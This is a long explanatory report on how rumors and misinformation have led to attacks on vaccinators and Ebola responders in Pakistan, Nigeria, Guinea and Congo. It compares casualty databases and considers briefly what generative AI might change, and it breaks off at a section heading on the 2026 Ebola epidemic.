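# How generative AI could change the rumors that endanger aid and health workers

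## What counts as a rumor, and what counts as an attack on a responder

Aid and health workers often work among frightened people who have little reason to trust them. In several countries, crowds have attacked them after hearing that they were spreading the disease they had come to fight. On October 6, 2025, crowds in two villages in Tshopo, a province in the northeast of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, killed four health workers who had come to carry out vaccination surveys. Young men in one of the villages had accused the team of secretly spreading an illness that made men's genitals shrink. Reuters reported in *Fake rumors, real killings* (2026) that the illness did not exist.

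Attacks like this one are older than generative AI, the software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Whether that software makes them more likely depends partly on the type of claim being spread and partly on the type of attack that follows, and public discussion tends to be vague about both. A responder is anyone doing frontline aid or health work, paid or unpaid, including local volunteers, burial teams, vaccinators and drivers as well as doctors.

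### Names for a claim

The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) devoted its main 2026 publication, the *World Disasters Report 2026*, to this subject. Its glossary defines rumors as "unverified information that spreads quickly within communities", which may later prove true, false or partly true. People pass rumors on to make sense of a situation that is uncertain or frightening. Word that soldiers are on the road toward a village is a rumor until somebody sees them, and the families who left because of it may have been right to go.

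The IFRC defines misinformation as false or inaccurate information that people share without meaning to deceive, and disinformation as false information that someone creates or spreads on purpose, to deceive or to cause harm. This distinction depends on intent, which outsiders can rarely see. A researcher who finds a voice message a month after a woman forwarded it to her relatives does not know whether she believed it. It is therefore more practical to use "misinformation" for any false or misleading content, whatever the sharer intended, and "disinformation" for the part of it that comes from people who know it is false and want to deceive.

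"Harmful information" is a broader term, which IFRC applies to any information that could cause or contribute to harm. Aid organizations use it to cover misinformation, disinformation, hate speech and anything else that might get someone hurt. It can include accurate information, such as a vaccinator's home address, because publishing it can be dangerous.

The Tshopo claim could fit each of these terms, depending on who was spreading it and when. At the beginning of October, a villager who heard that men were falling ill in this way, and could not check, was hearing a rumor. Churches and local media that put out testimonials presenting the illness as fact were spreading misinformation, and many of the people who shared the videos may well have believed them. The governor's office declared the story false on October 7, and officials who looked into five alleged cases found no evidence of any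 illness. After that, anyone who knew this and kept repeating the story to deceive people was spreading disinformation. Reuters found a video of one supposed cure still on the Facebook page of Boyoma Revolution, an online news site, with more than 300,000 views. The site acknowledged to Reuters that nothing showed the illness to be real, but gave no reason for keeping the video up. Reuters did not establish whether anyone at the site meant to deceive, so it is unclear whether the video was disinformation. The claim was harmful information throughout, even when everyone repeating it was sincere.

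The names overlap because they describe different things. "Rumor" describes what people know, "misinformation" describes the content, and "disinformation" describes the person spreading it.

### What generative AI can produce, and what it costs

Consumer products can now produce every form a rumor usually takes. A chatbot writes a news bulletin, a sermon or a neighborly message in seconds, in most widely spoken languages, and rewrites it as often as the user likes. Voice-cloning software imitates a particular person's voice from a short recording. Video generators turn a typed description into a clip of people who do not exist, or of real people doing things they never did; IFRC calls realistic media of this kind deepfakes. Synthetic media is the general term for images, audio and video made or altered with generative AI. Chatbots can also hold conversations and respond to each doubt a person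 raises. This allows automated persuasion, the use of generative AI to write messages or hold conversations meant to change what people believe or do.

Free versions of these products do much of this, and fuller access typically costs a few tens of dollars a month. Each additional message or picture costs close to nothing. Most of the expense used to be the skill and labor of actors, editors, translators and writers, and the software removes much of it. Quality varies more than price, with weaker output in languages that have little written material for the software to learn from, including many spoken in places where responders come under attack.

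Small sums can decide who gets to use AI tools. The Africa Infodemic Response Alliance, a network under the World Health Organization (WHO) that monitors false health information, has an AI platform for following online conversations. The alliance's director told Reuters that the platform is out of action because there is no money for the monthly subscriptions.

The rumors in Tshopo did not need generative AI. The videos that Reuters describes from there are recordings of people giving testimony, some of them on stage in front of a congregation, and Reuters does not describe any of them as generated. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, does blame cheap AI, together with social media, for deepening mistrust of medicine on the continent. Miscaptioning is an older method that also needs no AI. Someone presents real footage as showing a different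 event, place or date, which anyone who can type a caption can do.

### Four kinds of attack

Responders come to harm in very different ways, and rumors matter in only some of them.

Crowds sometimes act on rumors. Besides the Congolese case, Reuters reports attacks on health workers and community leaders in Mozambique and Malawi that followed false stories about cholera.

Armed groups also target responders on purpose, often because they suspect them of helping the other side. The Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition's *Care in the Crosshairs* (2026) reports that M23 rebels beheaded a nurse in North Kivu, in eastern Congo, after accusing the nurse of treating their opponents.

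War and ordinary crime kill people who happen to be there. In 2025, shelling of unknown origin hit a hospital in South Kivu and killed five health workers and four patients. A health worker in Kinshasa died during a gang's attempted robbery.

The remaining kind starts inside the response, with a grievance over pay, hiring or dismissal. It would include a guard who has gone months without wages and attacks the team he was protecting, or a dismissed driver who returns with friends to attack his former colleagues.

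These categories overlap. The accusation against the nurse in North Kivu was also an unverified claim, but that killing differs from the ones in Tshopo because an organized force acted on the claim. An armed group can start a rumor that leads a crowd to attack, and so can a man who did not get a job with the vaccination campaign. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A correction on local radio may reach a frightened village, but it does not protect a hospital from shelling.

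### What the yearly counts include

Humanitarian Outcomes, a research organization, has run the Aid Worker Security Database since 2005. According to its *Aid Worker Security Report* (2026), attackers killed 350 aid workers in 2025, wounded 322 and kidnapped 235, while state authorities detained or arrested another 280. Only 2024 was deadlier, with 387 killed, and as recently as 2022 the figure was 119. The UN's humanitarian office reported 82 killed, 97 injured and 39 kidnapped in 2026 by August 19, in a statement that allAfrica carried as *World Humanitarian Day 2026* (2026). That is a much slower pace, though Humanitarian Outcomes keeps adding and correcting cases long after they happen. Doctors Without Borders, using the same database, reports in *States are failing to protect civilians and medical care during war* that locally hired staff make up 98 percent of the aid workers killed.

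Humanitarian Outcomes' *Aid Worker Security Database (AWSD) Codebook* (2026) includes staff and volunteers of nonprofit aid agencies, as well as the agencies' drivers, guards and contractors. It excludes government health workers unless aid money supports their facility or pays their salary, as it would in a state-run Ebola program with World Bank funding. This is a serious gap for research on rumors, since many vaccinators work for the state. An attack must also involve death, rape or sexual assault, an injury that needs medical treatment, or a kidnapping or detention of more than 24 hours. The database would therefore omit an attack in which a team escaped a stone-throwing crowd with only bruises, even if the team never went back to the village.

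Users of the Humanitarian Outcomes database also cannot search for rumors, because it has no code for what the attackers believed. Coders can mark an attack as mob violence, and they can mark the attacker as an aid recipient or a staff member with a grievance. The motive categories are political, economic, incidental, disputed, other and unknown, and a crowd that thinks it is stopping poisoners does not fit neatly into any of the specific ones. In most recorded attacks, Humanitarian Outcomes cannot confirm who the attackers were.

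The Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition, a group of more than 40 organizations, tracks attacks on health care rather than on aid. For 2025 it recorded 2,546 incidents in 33 countries, in which attackers killed 455 health workers. It uses WHO's definition of an attack, which covers threats and obstruction as well as physical violence, so a looted pharmacy and an ambulance that soldiers hold at a checkpoint both count. Most of the dead worked for national health services. Only 19 were local staff within the internationally supported aid system, so the coalition and Humanitarian Outcomes mostly count different people.

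The Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition counts an incident only if the country is in armed conflict and the attacker belonged to a party to that conflict. This excludes violence by patients and crowds of villagers, which is a problem for studying rumors. The coalition reports at least 32 health workers killed in Congo in 2025 and gives the same figure for the eastern provinces alone, a group that does not include Tshopo. Its total therefore appears to omit the four deaths in Tshopo on October 6.

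WHO keeps its own register, the Surveillance System for Attacks on Health Care. It held 1,385 attacks for 2025 when the coalition checked it in April 2026, a little over half the coalition's number. The register covers emergencies in general, including epidemics, so in principle it can pick up a mob attack in a country at peace. It also counts patients among the dead, which makes its death tolls much higher than the others. According to WHO's *Attacks push Sudan's health system to the brink* (2026), 65 attacks in Sudan killed 1,620 people in 2025, 82 percent of the deaths WHO recorded worldwide, which implies a global total of nearly 2,000. WHO had recorded 914 attacks and 911 deaths for 2026 by about the middle of August, CTV News reported in *WHO decries lack of justice over 10,000 attacks on health care*. WHO does not assign blame, and it publishes only the country where each attack happened,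 so an outsider can rarely match an entry to a particular village.

All of these figures are uncertain minimums. When researchers compared the coalition's 2017 data with WHO's, event by event, only 12.9 percent of the incidents appeared in both. By May 2025, Insecurity Insight, which collects the coalition's data, had counted 617 health workers killed in Gaza in 2024. A year later, its count for 2024 was 757. Adding the three totals together would count some victims more than once.

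### How much of the violence rumors explain

Rumors do not explain most of the deaths in these counts. Of the 350 aid workers killed in 2025, 186 (53 percent) died in Gaza, and Humanitarian Outcomes attributes 68 percent of those deaths to aerial bombardment. Another 71 died in Sudan, mostly from small-arms fire in a civil war. The remaining 93 deaths, about 27 percent, include victims of the wars in Ukraine, South Sudan and eastern Congo, so the share killed by crowds acting on rumors must be far smaller than 27 percent.

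Gaza accounts for a smaller but still large share of the coalition's figures. The Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition's *Occupied Palestinian Territory* (2026) reports that at least 128 health workers were killed in the Gaza Strip in 2025, about 28 percent of the 455 killed. State forces were responsible for 64 percent of the incidents the coalition recorded across all countries. In WHO's data for 2026, attacks with heavy weapons are the most common type.

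An older figure covers crowd violence directly. In an infographic for World Humanitarian Day, IOM (2018), the UN's migration agency, attributed 1 percent of the 158 attacks on aid workers in 2017, or one or two attacks, to mob violence and rioting. Some riots have nothing to do with rumors. The context of another 13 percent of the attacks was unknown.

The true share is probably higher than these numbers because of who they leave out. The coalition's data cannot be used to calculate a share, since its rules exclude crowds. A worldwide percentage is also a poor guide to the danger in any one place. Nobody was bombing Tshopo, but the four people killed there in a single day equal more than 1 percent of all aid workers killed worldwide that year. The Africa Infodemic Response Alliance links at least 17 killings to the same rumor, including those four, although Reuters could not verify the others.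 Any of the other 13 who were not aid or health workers are missing from all of these counts.

Attacks can disrupt health work as well as kill people. WHO verified 12 attacks on health care in Congo between May 2026, when an Ebola outbreak was declared there, and mid-August. Altaf Musani, who directs WHO's disaster management unit, said the attacks had disrupted contact tracing, treatment and the search for new cases, CTV News reported.

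## Rumors against vaccinators in Pakistan, Nigeria and Congo

Vaccinators give medicine to people who are not sick. A parent who allows polio drops for a healthy child sees no cure, and if the child vomits that evening, the parent will naturally suspect the drops. Polio teams return to the same households several times a year, often backed by the government or a foreign donor. Some of the best-documented rumors about responders developed around these visits in Pakistan and Nigeria.

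### The CIA's sham vaccination drive

In Pakistan, the suspicion that vaccination drives were a cover for spying turned out to be correct in one case. In early 2011 the CIA wanted proof that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a compound in the city of Abbottabad. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive there, hoping to get DNA from the children in the compound and compare it with DNA from bin Laden's dead sister. Afridi hired junior health workers who did not know its real purpose. They started in a poor neighborhood in March and moved a few weeks later to the rich suburb where the compound stood. One nurse reportedly got inside, but it is still unclear whether anyone obtained DNA. US forces killed bin Laden in May, and *The Guardian* revealed the scheme on July 11.

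The Pakistani Taliban, an armed movement fighting the state, had long preached that polio drops were a Western plot to sterilize Muslims. The Afridi case gave its leaders a true example of spying to point to. A Taliban religious edict of June 2012 cited Afridi and warned that "polio agents could also be spies". The case was no evidence that the drops sterilized girls or contained pig fat, but it probably made those claims easier to believe too.

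*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) measures how vaccination changed after the ruse became public. The two economists used a government household survey of 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012, and counted a vaccination only if the interviewer saw it on the child's card. Most Pakistani children who get a first polio dose get it within three months of birth, so parents of children born after July 2011 made the decision knowing about the ruse, while most parents of older children had already decided. The economists also ranked districts by the vote share of a coalition of Islamist parties in the 2008 election, because parents in districts where the coalition did well were more likely to hear and trust the Taliban's messages.

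Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. If vaccination fell from 60 to 45 percent in a district with strong Islamist support and from 60 to 58 percent in one with little, the method would subtract the 2-point fall from the 15-point fall and attribute the remaining 13 points to the news and the propaganda that used it. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed vaccination equally in both districts, such as a national shortage of vaccine. The method works only if vaccination would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both places. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann offer evidence that vaccination rates in districts with more and less Islamist support had followed similar trends before the news broke.

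In the real data, vaccination rates in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support fell 23 to 39 percent relative to districts at the 10th percentile. In the 2021 working paper behind the article, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann also link each additional standard deviation of Islamist support to 0.8 more polio cases per district, as many as the average district had in total.

Parents' beliefs seem to account for most of the fall. Vaccination drives did not become less intense in the districts with more Islamist support, so parents there could still accept the drops. The fall was larger for girls, which fits the sterilization claim, and the effect came from districts where many people ignored or distrusted mainstream media. Fear of the Taliban, the main rival explanation, may explain a little of the drop, because some of the survey's interviews took place after gunmen began killing vaccinators.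 But the killings began only in July 2012, when the youngest children in the sample were newborns, and the survey left out the tribal areas where many of the attacks took place. The estimate also combines the effects of a true story and of the propaganda built on it, and nobody can say how much either would have done alone.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann measured refusals, so the evidence on violence is limited to the order of events and what the militants said. A Taliban spokesman banned vaccinators from North Waziristan in June 2012 until American drone strikes ended, according to *Vaccine case study* by First Draft, a nonprofit that studied misinformation. The spying claim was therefore one grievance among several. After the deans of twelve public health schools protested, the White House announced that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programs as cover.

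### Peshawar, April 2019

By 2019 Pakistan was close to ending polio, with 12 cases in all of 2018. A new national vaccination campaign began on April 22. Health officials in the northwestern province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa had decided to give vitamin A along with the polio drops, to help malnourished children. Vitamin A can cause stomach pain or vomiting in a child who has not eaten. The campaign's provincial coordinator told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that this happened to a few children in Mashokhel, a suburb of the provincial capital, Peshawar. Residents were soon saying that at least 60 children had fallen ill, according to RFE/RL's account, *Mass Panic, Propaganda, And Mobs*.

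Reuters reported in *Dreadful rumours stoke hostility to polio eradication campaign* (Dawn, 2019) that a provincial inquiry traced the false stories to two schools on the edge of the city that had repeatedly refused vaccinators. A private school teacher from the area appeared in two videos. In one, filmed at a hospital, he says the vaccine had expired and tells the children around him to fall asleep, which they pretend to do. In the other, filmed outside a hospital, he tells reporters that some of the children have died.

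The staging is on camera, so the hospital video can fairly be called disinformation. It is less clear how far the plan extended. Officials called the panic a planned conspiracy, and police arrested the teacher that day and at least 12 people the next. Officials suspected a religious party of links to the schools' owners, but one of its leaders denied any connection and endorsed the vaccine. First Draft could not establish where the videos first appeared because the platforms had deleted much of the material.

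Clerics broadcast warnings through mosque loudspeakers, local news outlets repeated the claims, and friends phoned one another. One father who got a call at work told RFE/RL that he "couldn't even think about the authenticity of the news". He hurried home and took his children, who had received the drops that day, to a hospital, where doctors found nothing wrong. According to First Draft, the loudspeaker warnings came after the social media posts and press reports, but RFE/RL reported that clerics were warning parents while the videos were still spreading. Neither order is certain. First Draft had no access to WhatsApp messages, which it suspected carried a good deal of the misinformation.

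Peshawar's three main hospitals reported that parents brought in 25,000 children on April 22, and the total reached 45,000 by the end of the week. Lady Reading Hospital, which has 500 beds, received about 5,000 of them in the first 12 hours. Several children had stomach pain or were vomiting, but no children died.

In response, a crowd of about 500 burned a clinic in Mashokhel, though nobody was hurt in the fire. Other crowds blocked a highway and stoned cars. Over the following week, militants and angry parents in various parts of the country harassed polio workers and beat dozens of them with stones.

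The provincial health minister held a press conference that same night and said a preliminary investigation had found no sign that the vaccine was unsafe or out of date. Well-known doctors posted reassurances, but a hospital official told RFE/RL that nobody seemed ready to believe them. The provincial branch of the ruling party reposted the teacher's two videos with a message calling them false, and those posts had a little over 5,000 views when DFRLab, a research group that tracks disinformation, recorded them for *Killer content*. A Facebook video of a man said to have lost four children to the drops had more than 856,000. DFRLab could not confirm who he was or where he was filmed.

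The Peshawar crowds did not kill the three people whose deaths some accounts attribute to the panic. First Draft's introduction says three people died "in the hysteria", but the same study later places the killings over the following week. Reports from the time describe three separate shootings. A gunman killed a police officer in Bannu on April 23 as he went to join a polio team, and another killed an officer guarding a team in Buner on April 24. RFE/RL reported that on April 25, in Chaman, a town in Balochistan province, two men on a motorcycle killed a 35-year-old polio worker named Nasreen and seriously wounded a colleague. DFRLab's account appears to count the Chaman attack twice.

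Whether the rumor contributed to the shootings is less clear. Reuters attributed them to militants, who had been killing vaccinators and their guards since 2012, long before the panic in Peshawar. Still, three killings in three days is a lot, and a gunman may find it easier to strike when the public already regards vaccinators as poisoners. Pakistan's polio emergency center connected the two. On April 26 it halted the whole campaign to protect some 270,000 field staff, saying the threat had emerged "after the Peshawar incident", according to DW's *Pakistan halts anti-polio drive after attacks* (2019).

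The panic did more damage to vaccination than to buildings. In Nowshera, a district near Peshawar, refusals rose from 256 in March to 88,000 in April. First Draft reports that more than two million children went without vaccination afterward, and that Pakistan had 144 polio cases in 2019, 92 of them in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. Some of the rise in polio cases would have happened without the panic, but it is unclear how much.

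The hospital video was filmed on a phone, with a teacher and some children who agreed to lie down. Nobody used generative AI, and no consumer product could have generated such a video in April 2019.

### Gunmen and police escorts in Pakistan, 2025–26

Most killings around Pakistan's polio campaigns resemble the three April shootings rather than the Mashokhel fire. Insecurity Insight's *Pakistan* (2026) records three vaccinators killed and seven kidnapped in 2025, compared with four killed in 2024. Attacks and threats against polio campaigns fell from 25 to ten. The kidnappers released some polio workers only after the workers agreed to quit.

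Unidentified attackers shot and killed a vaccinator named Rehmanullah in Karachi on October 9, 2025, while he was on his way to work. His cousin said that his phone, wallet and motorcycle were still there, which suggested that the motive was not robbery, according to i News Pakistan's *Anti-polio worker shot dead in Karachi ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2025). The article contains no other evidence about the motive.

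Counts of vaccinators killed leave out most of the deaths in attacks on polio teams, because most of the victims are police escorts. Official data for Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, published in the newspaper Dawn's *Violence against polio teams in KP on the decline* (2025), show that these attacks have killed 96 people since 2012, including 61 police officers and 27 health workers. In about the first ten months of 2025, the province recorded four officers and one civilian killed, and 17 health workers kidnapped. The kidnapping figure is more than twice Insecurity Insight's number of kidnapped vaccinators for the whole country, so at least one count is wrong or the two define kidnapping differently.

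The pattern continued in 2026:

| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April | Dera Murad Jamali, Balochistan | Gunmen killed a constable while the vaccination team was at lunch |
| May 18 | Bajaur, Khyber Pakhtunkhwa | Militants on motorcycles killed two officers in separate attacks |
| September 22 | Nushki, Balochistan | Gunmen killed two officers while vaccinators were inside a house |
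| November 2 | Tank, Khyber Pakhtunkhwa | Gunmen kidnapped four polio workers |
| November 3 | Mohmand, Khyber Pakhtunkhwa | Gunmen killed two officers and wounded a third |
| November 4 | Jamrud, Khyber Pakhtunkhwa | Gunmen kidnapped a campaign supervisor |

Together, five news reports of attacks in Pakistan describe the deaths of seven officers and no vaccinators: Arab News' *Policeman killed as militants attack polio camp in Pakistan* (2026), Camino Gonzalez's *Pakistan* (2026), Associated Press' *Gunmen kill 2 police officers guarding polio workers in southwestern Pakistan* (2026), ABC News' *Suspected militants kill 2 police officers guarding polio workers in Pakistan* (2026) and IANS's *Pakistan* (2026). They cover only particular attacks, so the list may well be incomplete.

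Militants still say in public that the drops are a Western plot to sterilize children, and some of them may believe it. The claim also helps them discredit a state service and justify shooting police officers, whom they attack anyway. Persuading every parent in Mohmand that the vaccine is safe would do little to stop militants who want to kill police.

Polio cases in Pakistan fell from 73 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. The country reported its eighth case of 2026 on November 1, and six of the eight were in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa.

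### Kano: a boycott and a radio program

Muslim clerics in northern Nigeria alleged that the polio vaccine could make girls infertile, as part of an American-led plan to reduce Africa's population. The government of Kano State acted on this sterilization rumor and suspended polio vaccination from August 2003 until September 2004. According to WHO figures in *Vaccinator killings set back Nigerian polio eradication drive*, a news report written after the 2013 killings, the suspension helped the virus spread to 17 countries that had been free of polio, among them Sudan, Angola and Somalia. Sermons and an official order caused this damage without a mob or a video.

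Nine years later, much less time separated the rumor from the violence. On February 8, 2013, gunmen attacked two polio clinics in the city of Kano, killing at least nine women who were giving out the vaccine, according to the Associated Press, or at least ten people, according to the AFP news agency. Two days earlier, a local station, Wazobia FM, had broadcast an episode of the popular program *Sandar Girma* about the polio campaign.

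Accounts of that episode disagree. IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, says the producer described how aides to a traditional title holder manhandled one of the station's reporters after the title holder had turned vaccinators away from his children. AFP's article in Medical Xpress, *Nigeria journalists get bail in polio attacks case* (2013), says the story was about forced vaccination. The reporter said he was beaten and his equipment taken at the home of a cleric whom health officials were trying to make immunize his children. According to the report on the setback to eradication, the journalists accused chiefs and officials of taking Western money to impose a harmful campaign. The police alleged that the journalists had called the vaccine a conspiracy to make women infertile.

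If officials were forcing families to accept the vaccine, a radio station had good reason to report it, and listeners could be angry about it without believing anything false. But the infertility claim was false, and the case against the journalists depended on their having spread it.

Police arrested two journalists and a cleric, arguing that their on-air comments had inflamed the region and caused the killings, according to the Associated Press' *3 charged in polio killings* (2013). The charges included criminal conspiracy, abetment and inciting a disturbance, and a court soon gave the three bail. The Committee to Protect Journalists, a press-freedom group, wanted the charges dropped, and its *Nigerian journalists charged for criticizing polio campaign* (2013) described the offense as criticism of how local officials had run the campaign. On February 22 the federal broadcasting regulator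 revoked the station's license, saying the program had broken a rule against language likely to incite crime, according to the committee's *Nigerian broadcast regulator closes down radio station* (2013).

The public evidence is too weak to say that the broadcast caused the attacks. It consists of the two-day gap between them and the police's claim of a link, and it does not show that the gunmen heard the program or that they would not have attacked without it. Armed attacks on two clinics on the same day look planned rather than spontaneous, and two days is little time to plan them from scratch. The broadcast may have influenced the choice of target or the date.

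### Tshopo, October 2025

The killings in Tshopo are the clearest of the three cases because the attackers told their victims what they suspected them of. According to the rumor, a handshake with a stranger was enough to bring on the supposed illness, so any unfamiliar visitor, including a vaccinator, could seem like a threat.

Even the Africa Infodemic Response Alliance, which followed the rumor most closely, has given two accounts of where it began. Its *Infodemic Insights Report* (2025), from the end of that October, traces the rumor to local WhatsApp groups and Facebook pages. The alliance's director later told Reuters that it started in communities and then moved to social media and local news. The two accounts may describe the same thing, since a WhatsApp group in a small town is largely made up of people from that community. The alliance's manager for Congo heard about the rumor in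 early October from a colleague, who reported that it was spreading in the province.

Churches then supplied what looked like proof that the illness was real. On October 3 a church in Kisangani, the provincial capital, posted a video in which its pastor claimed a miracle cure. In another video, which a prominent worker at a megachurch posted on TikTok, a taxi driver on stage at a Christian gathering said the church's pastor had healed him through prayer. Viewers who believed these testimonies also had to believe that the illness existed. The alliance's analysts thought the religious endorsement and the use of video as evidence had strengthened the belief more than doctors' statements could weaken it.

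The young men who accused the survey team on October 6 lived in Ilambi, a village in the Isangi area. They saw outsiders in high-visibility vests carrying tablet computers. Two of the team, both medical doctors, tried to explain that their research was on vaccines and had nothing to do with the illness, but the crowd killed them there, burning at least one of them. One colleague escaped. Two others reached the nearby village of Yafira and asked a policeman for help, but a crowd killed them as well. The alliance's report places all four deaths in Ilambi, but Reuters is the better source on this point because it spoke to the survivor and to an official who had seen the completed review of the incident.

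The governor's office issued its denial one day after the killings, at least four days after the first church video, and probably longer after the first warnings. The alliance reports that people considered the official messages late because the videos had already spread widely. In Peshawar, the minister spoke on the day the panic began, but that was also too late.

The violence continued after the denial. The alliance's report lists further deaths in several neighborhoods of Kisangani and threats against health workers in Basoko, elsewhere in the province. Health workers across Tshopo went on strike for 48 hours, keeping only minimum services. In March 2026, according to local media reports that the alliance cites, a crowd in the southern province of Lualaba lynched a woman accused of spreading the disease. Her death is among the 17 or more that the alliance links to the rumor. Apart from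 the health workers, several of the victims seem to have been ordinary residents accused by their neighbors.

The alliance's report discusses at some length why the Tshopo videos persuaded people. Neither it nor the Reuters account mentions generated content, but neither describes a forensic test of the clips, so a generated one could have gone unnoticed. It would have done little to make the videos more persuasive, though. Reuters traced two of the testimonials to churches in Kisangani, and the speakers were pastors and worshippers there whom some viewers would have known by sight.

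## Rumors against Ebola responders, from 2014 to the 2026 epidemic

Ebola teams ask more of families than polio vaccinators, who need only a minute at the door. An Ebola team takes a sick relative to a fenced treatment center and, if the patient dies, keeps control of the body. Each step has a medical reason, because the virus spreads through the bodily fluids of people who are ill or dead. But to a family that distrusts the team, these steps can look like a kidnapping followed by the theft of a corpse.

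Similar suspicions arose during the plague outbreaks of the 16th and 17th centuries, when people accused health workers of keeping the contagion going, according to *Attacks on Health Care Workers in Historical Pandemics and COVID-19* (van Stekelenburg, De Cauwer and colleagues, 2022).

### Why Ebola control breeds suspicion

Funerals in Congo often last several days, and relatives may wash and touch the dead. The body of someone who died of Ebola can still infect them, so a team in protective gear seals it in a bag and buries it. Responders call this a safe and dignified burial and try to adapt it to the family's rites. Babou Rukengeza of Save the Children told the BBC that relatives object because a funeral is their last chance to touch the person (the article also appeared on Graphic Online as *'They said it isn't real'*). The sealed bag also hides the face, so the family has to trust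 the team about who is inside.

One rumor about these bags during the 2018–20 epidemic in eastern Congo was that the number on a bag showed how many more members of the family would die (Onyeneho, Aronu and colleagues, 2023, *Two Obstacles in Response Efforts to the Ebola Epidemic*). The researchers surveyed 800 adults in North Kivu and Ituri provinces and held 17 interviews and 20 group discussions. Some people doubted that Ebola existed because they never saw anyone who had it. Others said that treatment centers removed organs, and some patients fled after admission. Interviews and group discussions show the range of beliefs better than how common each one was. Several of the researchers also worked for WHO, which helped run the response they were studying.

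Treatment centers also have a high death rate, and people living nearby notice it. The current epidemic is caused by the Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus that has no approved vaccine or treatment. By December 2, 2026, Congo had 12,550 confirmed cases, 6,209 deaths and 3,512 recoveries, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Of the confirmed patients, 49.5 percent had died, but about 2,800 had no recorded outcome. Among the rest, 64 percent had died, although this figure may be too high if officials miss more recoveries than deaths.

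A rumor that a treatment center kills its patients can help raise the center's death rate, which makes the rumor look true to neighbors. Responders in Ituri told the BBC that fear of the centers keeps patients at home until they have little chance of surviving. Suppose that 40 percent of patients who come on the first day die, and 70 percent of those who wait a week. If the rumor persuades most families to wait a week, the center's death rate climbs toward 70 percent.

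Spending so much money on a single disease also causes suspicion. Measles killed about 6,000 people in Congo in 2019, while Ebola killed 2,299 in the east over nearly two years, according to Insecurity Insight's *Attacks on Health Care During the 10th Ebola Response*. Yet Ebola brought the foreign staff and the well-paid jobs. Residents called it "Ebola business", and parts of the accusation were true. Insecurity Insight describes a system of kickbacks in hiring and contracts, and expensive security escorts supplied by the army and armed groups. One informant said men had to give half their salary to whoever got them the job. Journalists found 50 women who accused aid workers in the response of sexual exploitation and abuse.

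In December 2018 the election commission excluded Beni and Butembo, two opposition strongholds in North Kivu, from the presidential vote, citing Ebola and insecurity. Residents who heard that Ebola was a scheme to disrupt the election could point to that decision as evidence. Local politicians had also encouraged denial. An employee of the Butembo town hall told Onyeneho and colleagues that one person who had spread hostile messages about the response later decided to get vaccinated.

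### Womey, September 2014

The largest Ebola epidemic began in the forests of southeastern Guinea and killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016. Many people in the forest region already distrusted the state, which had once campaigned to eliminate their religious practices. In late August 2014, a riot broke out in Nzérékoré, the region's main city, after a rumor that a team disinfecting a market was spreading the virus.

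On September 16 a delegation of local officials, health workers, a preacher and radio journalists drove to Womey, a village near the city, to explain how to avoid Ebola. Villagers who suspected the visitors of bringing the disease attacked them with stones and machetes. Two days later searchers found eight bodies, some of them in the septic tank of the village school. In April 2015 a Guinean court sentenced 11 people to life in prison for the killings.

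The Womey delegation had come to talk, not to take away a patient or a body. People who believed that outsiders carried Ebola could think that even an information visit would infect them. Few people in rural Guinea used the internet in 2014, so the rumor must have reached most villagers by word of mouth.

### North Kivu and Ituri, 2018–20

The next major epidemic began on August 1, 2018, in a part of Congo where armed groups had been killing civilians for decades. In February 2019 attackers struck treatment centers in Katwa and Butembo, and both closed. On April 19 militiamen killed Richard Mouzoko, an epidemiologist, while he was chairing a meeting of responders in Butembo. Insecurity Insight's sources said the killers saw certain people as an obstacle to the flow of money. In July unidentified attackers killed two Congolese Ebola workers in the village of Mukulia after months of threats.

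Insecurity Insight recorded 483 attacks on health care during this epidemic, in which 25 health workers died and 27 were kidnapped. Another 277 reported threats, only 17 of them international staff. Armed groups killed, injured or kidnapped at least 47 health workers, by Insecurity Insight's count. Rumors of forced vaccination and hysterectomies were widespread, but attackers rarely explained why they attacked, and it calls the evidence on motives circumstantial.

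Attacks peaked between February and May 2019, when responders stepped up their work in Katwa and Butembo. More visits to unwilling families may have caused more anger, and they gave attackers more teams to target. Some of the rise may also reflect more complete recording, because WHO, one of Insecurity Insight's main sources, began monitoring these attacks only in January 2019.

Other counts of this violence differ widely. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues cite a tally of 445 Ebola-related incidents worldwide up to March 2021, most of them in Congo, with 28 health workers killed and 72 injured. In the Global Terrorism Database, which the University of Maryland maintains, they found only 24 attacks on treatment facilities during the epidemic up to the end of 2019, with 23 people killed. The database includes an attack only if the attacker used fear to pursue a political, economic, religious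 or social goal.

The number of incidents varies by a factor of 20 between sources, while the number of deaths ranges only from 23 to 28. Killings are hard to miss, but the number of threats recorded depends on who asks and what they count. Even the death totals may not be directly comparable, because the terrorism database counts everyone who died and the other two sources count health workers.

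### The survey in Beni and Butembo

Patrick Vinck and colleagues (2019) measured distrust by interviewing 961 adults in Beni and Butembo in September 2018, about a month into the epidemic. They drew the sample in stages so that it would resemble the adult population of the two cities. Only about a third of respondents trusted the local authorities to represent their interests, and 25.5 percent did not believe the outbreak was real.

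People who had less trust in institutions or who believed misinformation were less likely to take precautions such as accepting a vaccine or going to a formal health facility. A survey taken at a single moment cannot show which came first. Distrust of the government may lead someone both to believe a rumor and to refuse the vaccine, in which case correcting the rumor would change little. Respondents also reported their own behavior, and the most distrustful may have been the least candid with interviewers.

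Vinck and colleagues studied precautions against Ebola, so their results cannot show whether people who denied Ebola were more likely to attack responders. A quarter of the adults in two cities denied it, and very few of them ever attacked anyone.

A more recent assessment by the charity ActionAid, cited by the BBC, suggests that about a third of respondents in Ituri do not consider Ebola a real disease and see it as a spiritual phenomenon or the work of sorcerers. Many people who reject Ebola have attended the funerals and explain the deaths differently, so neither survey should be read as showing that people deny the deaths.

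### The 2026 epidemic, from the first fires to October

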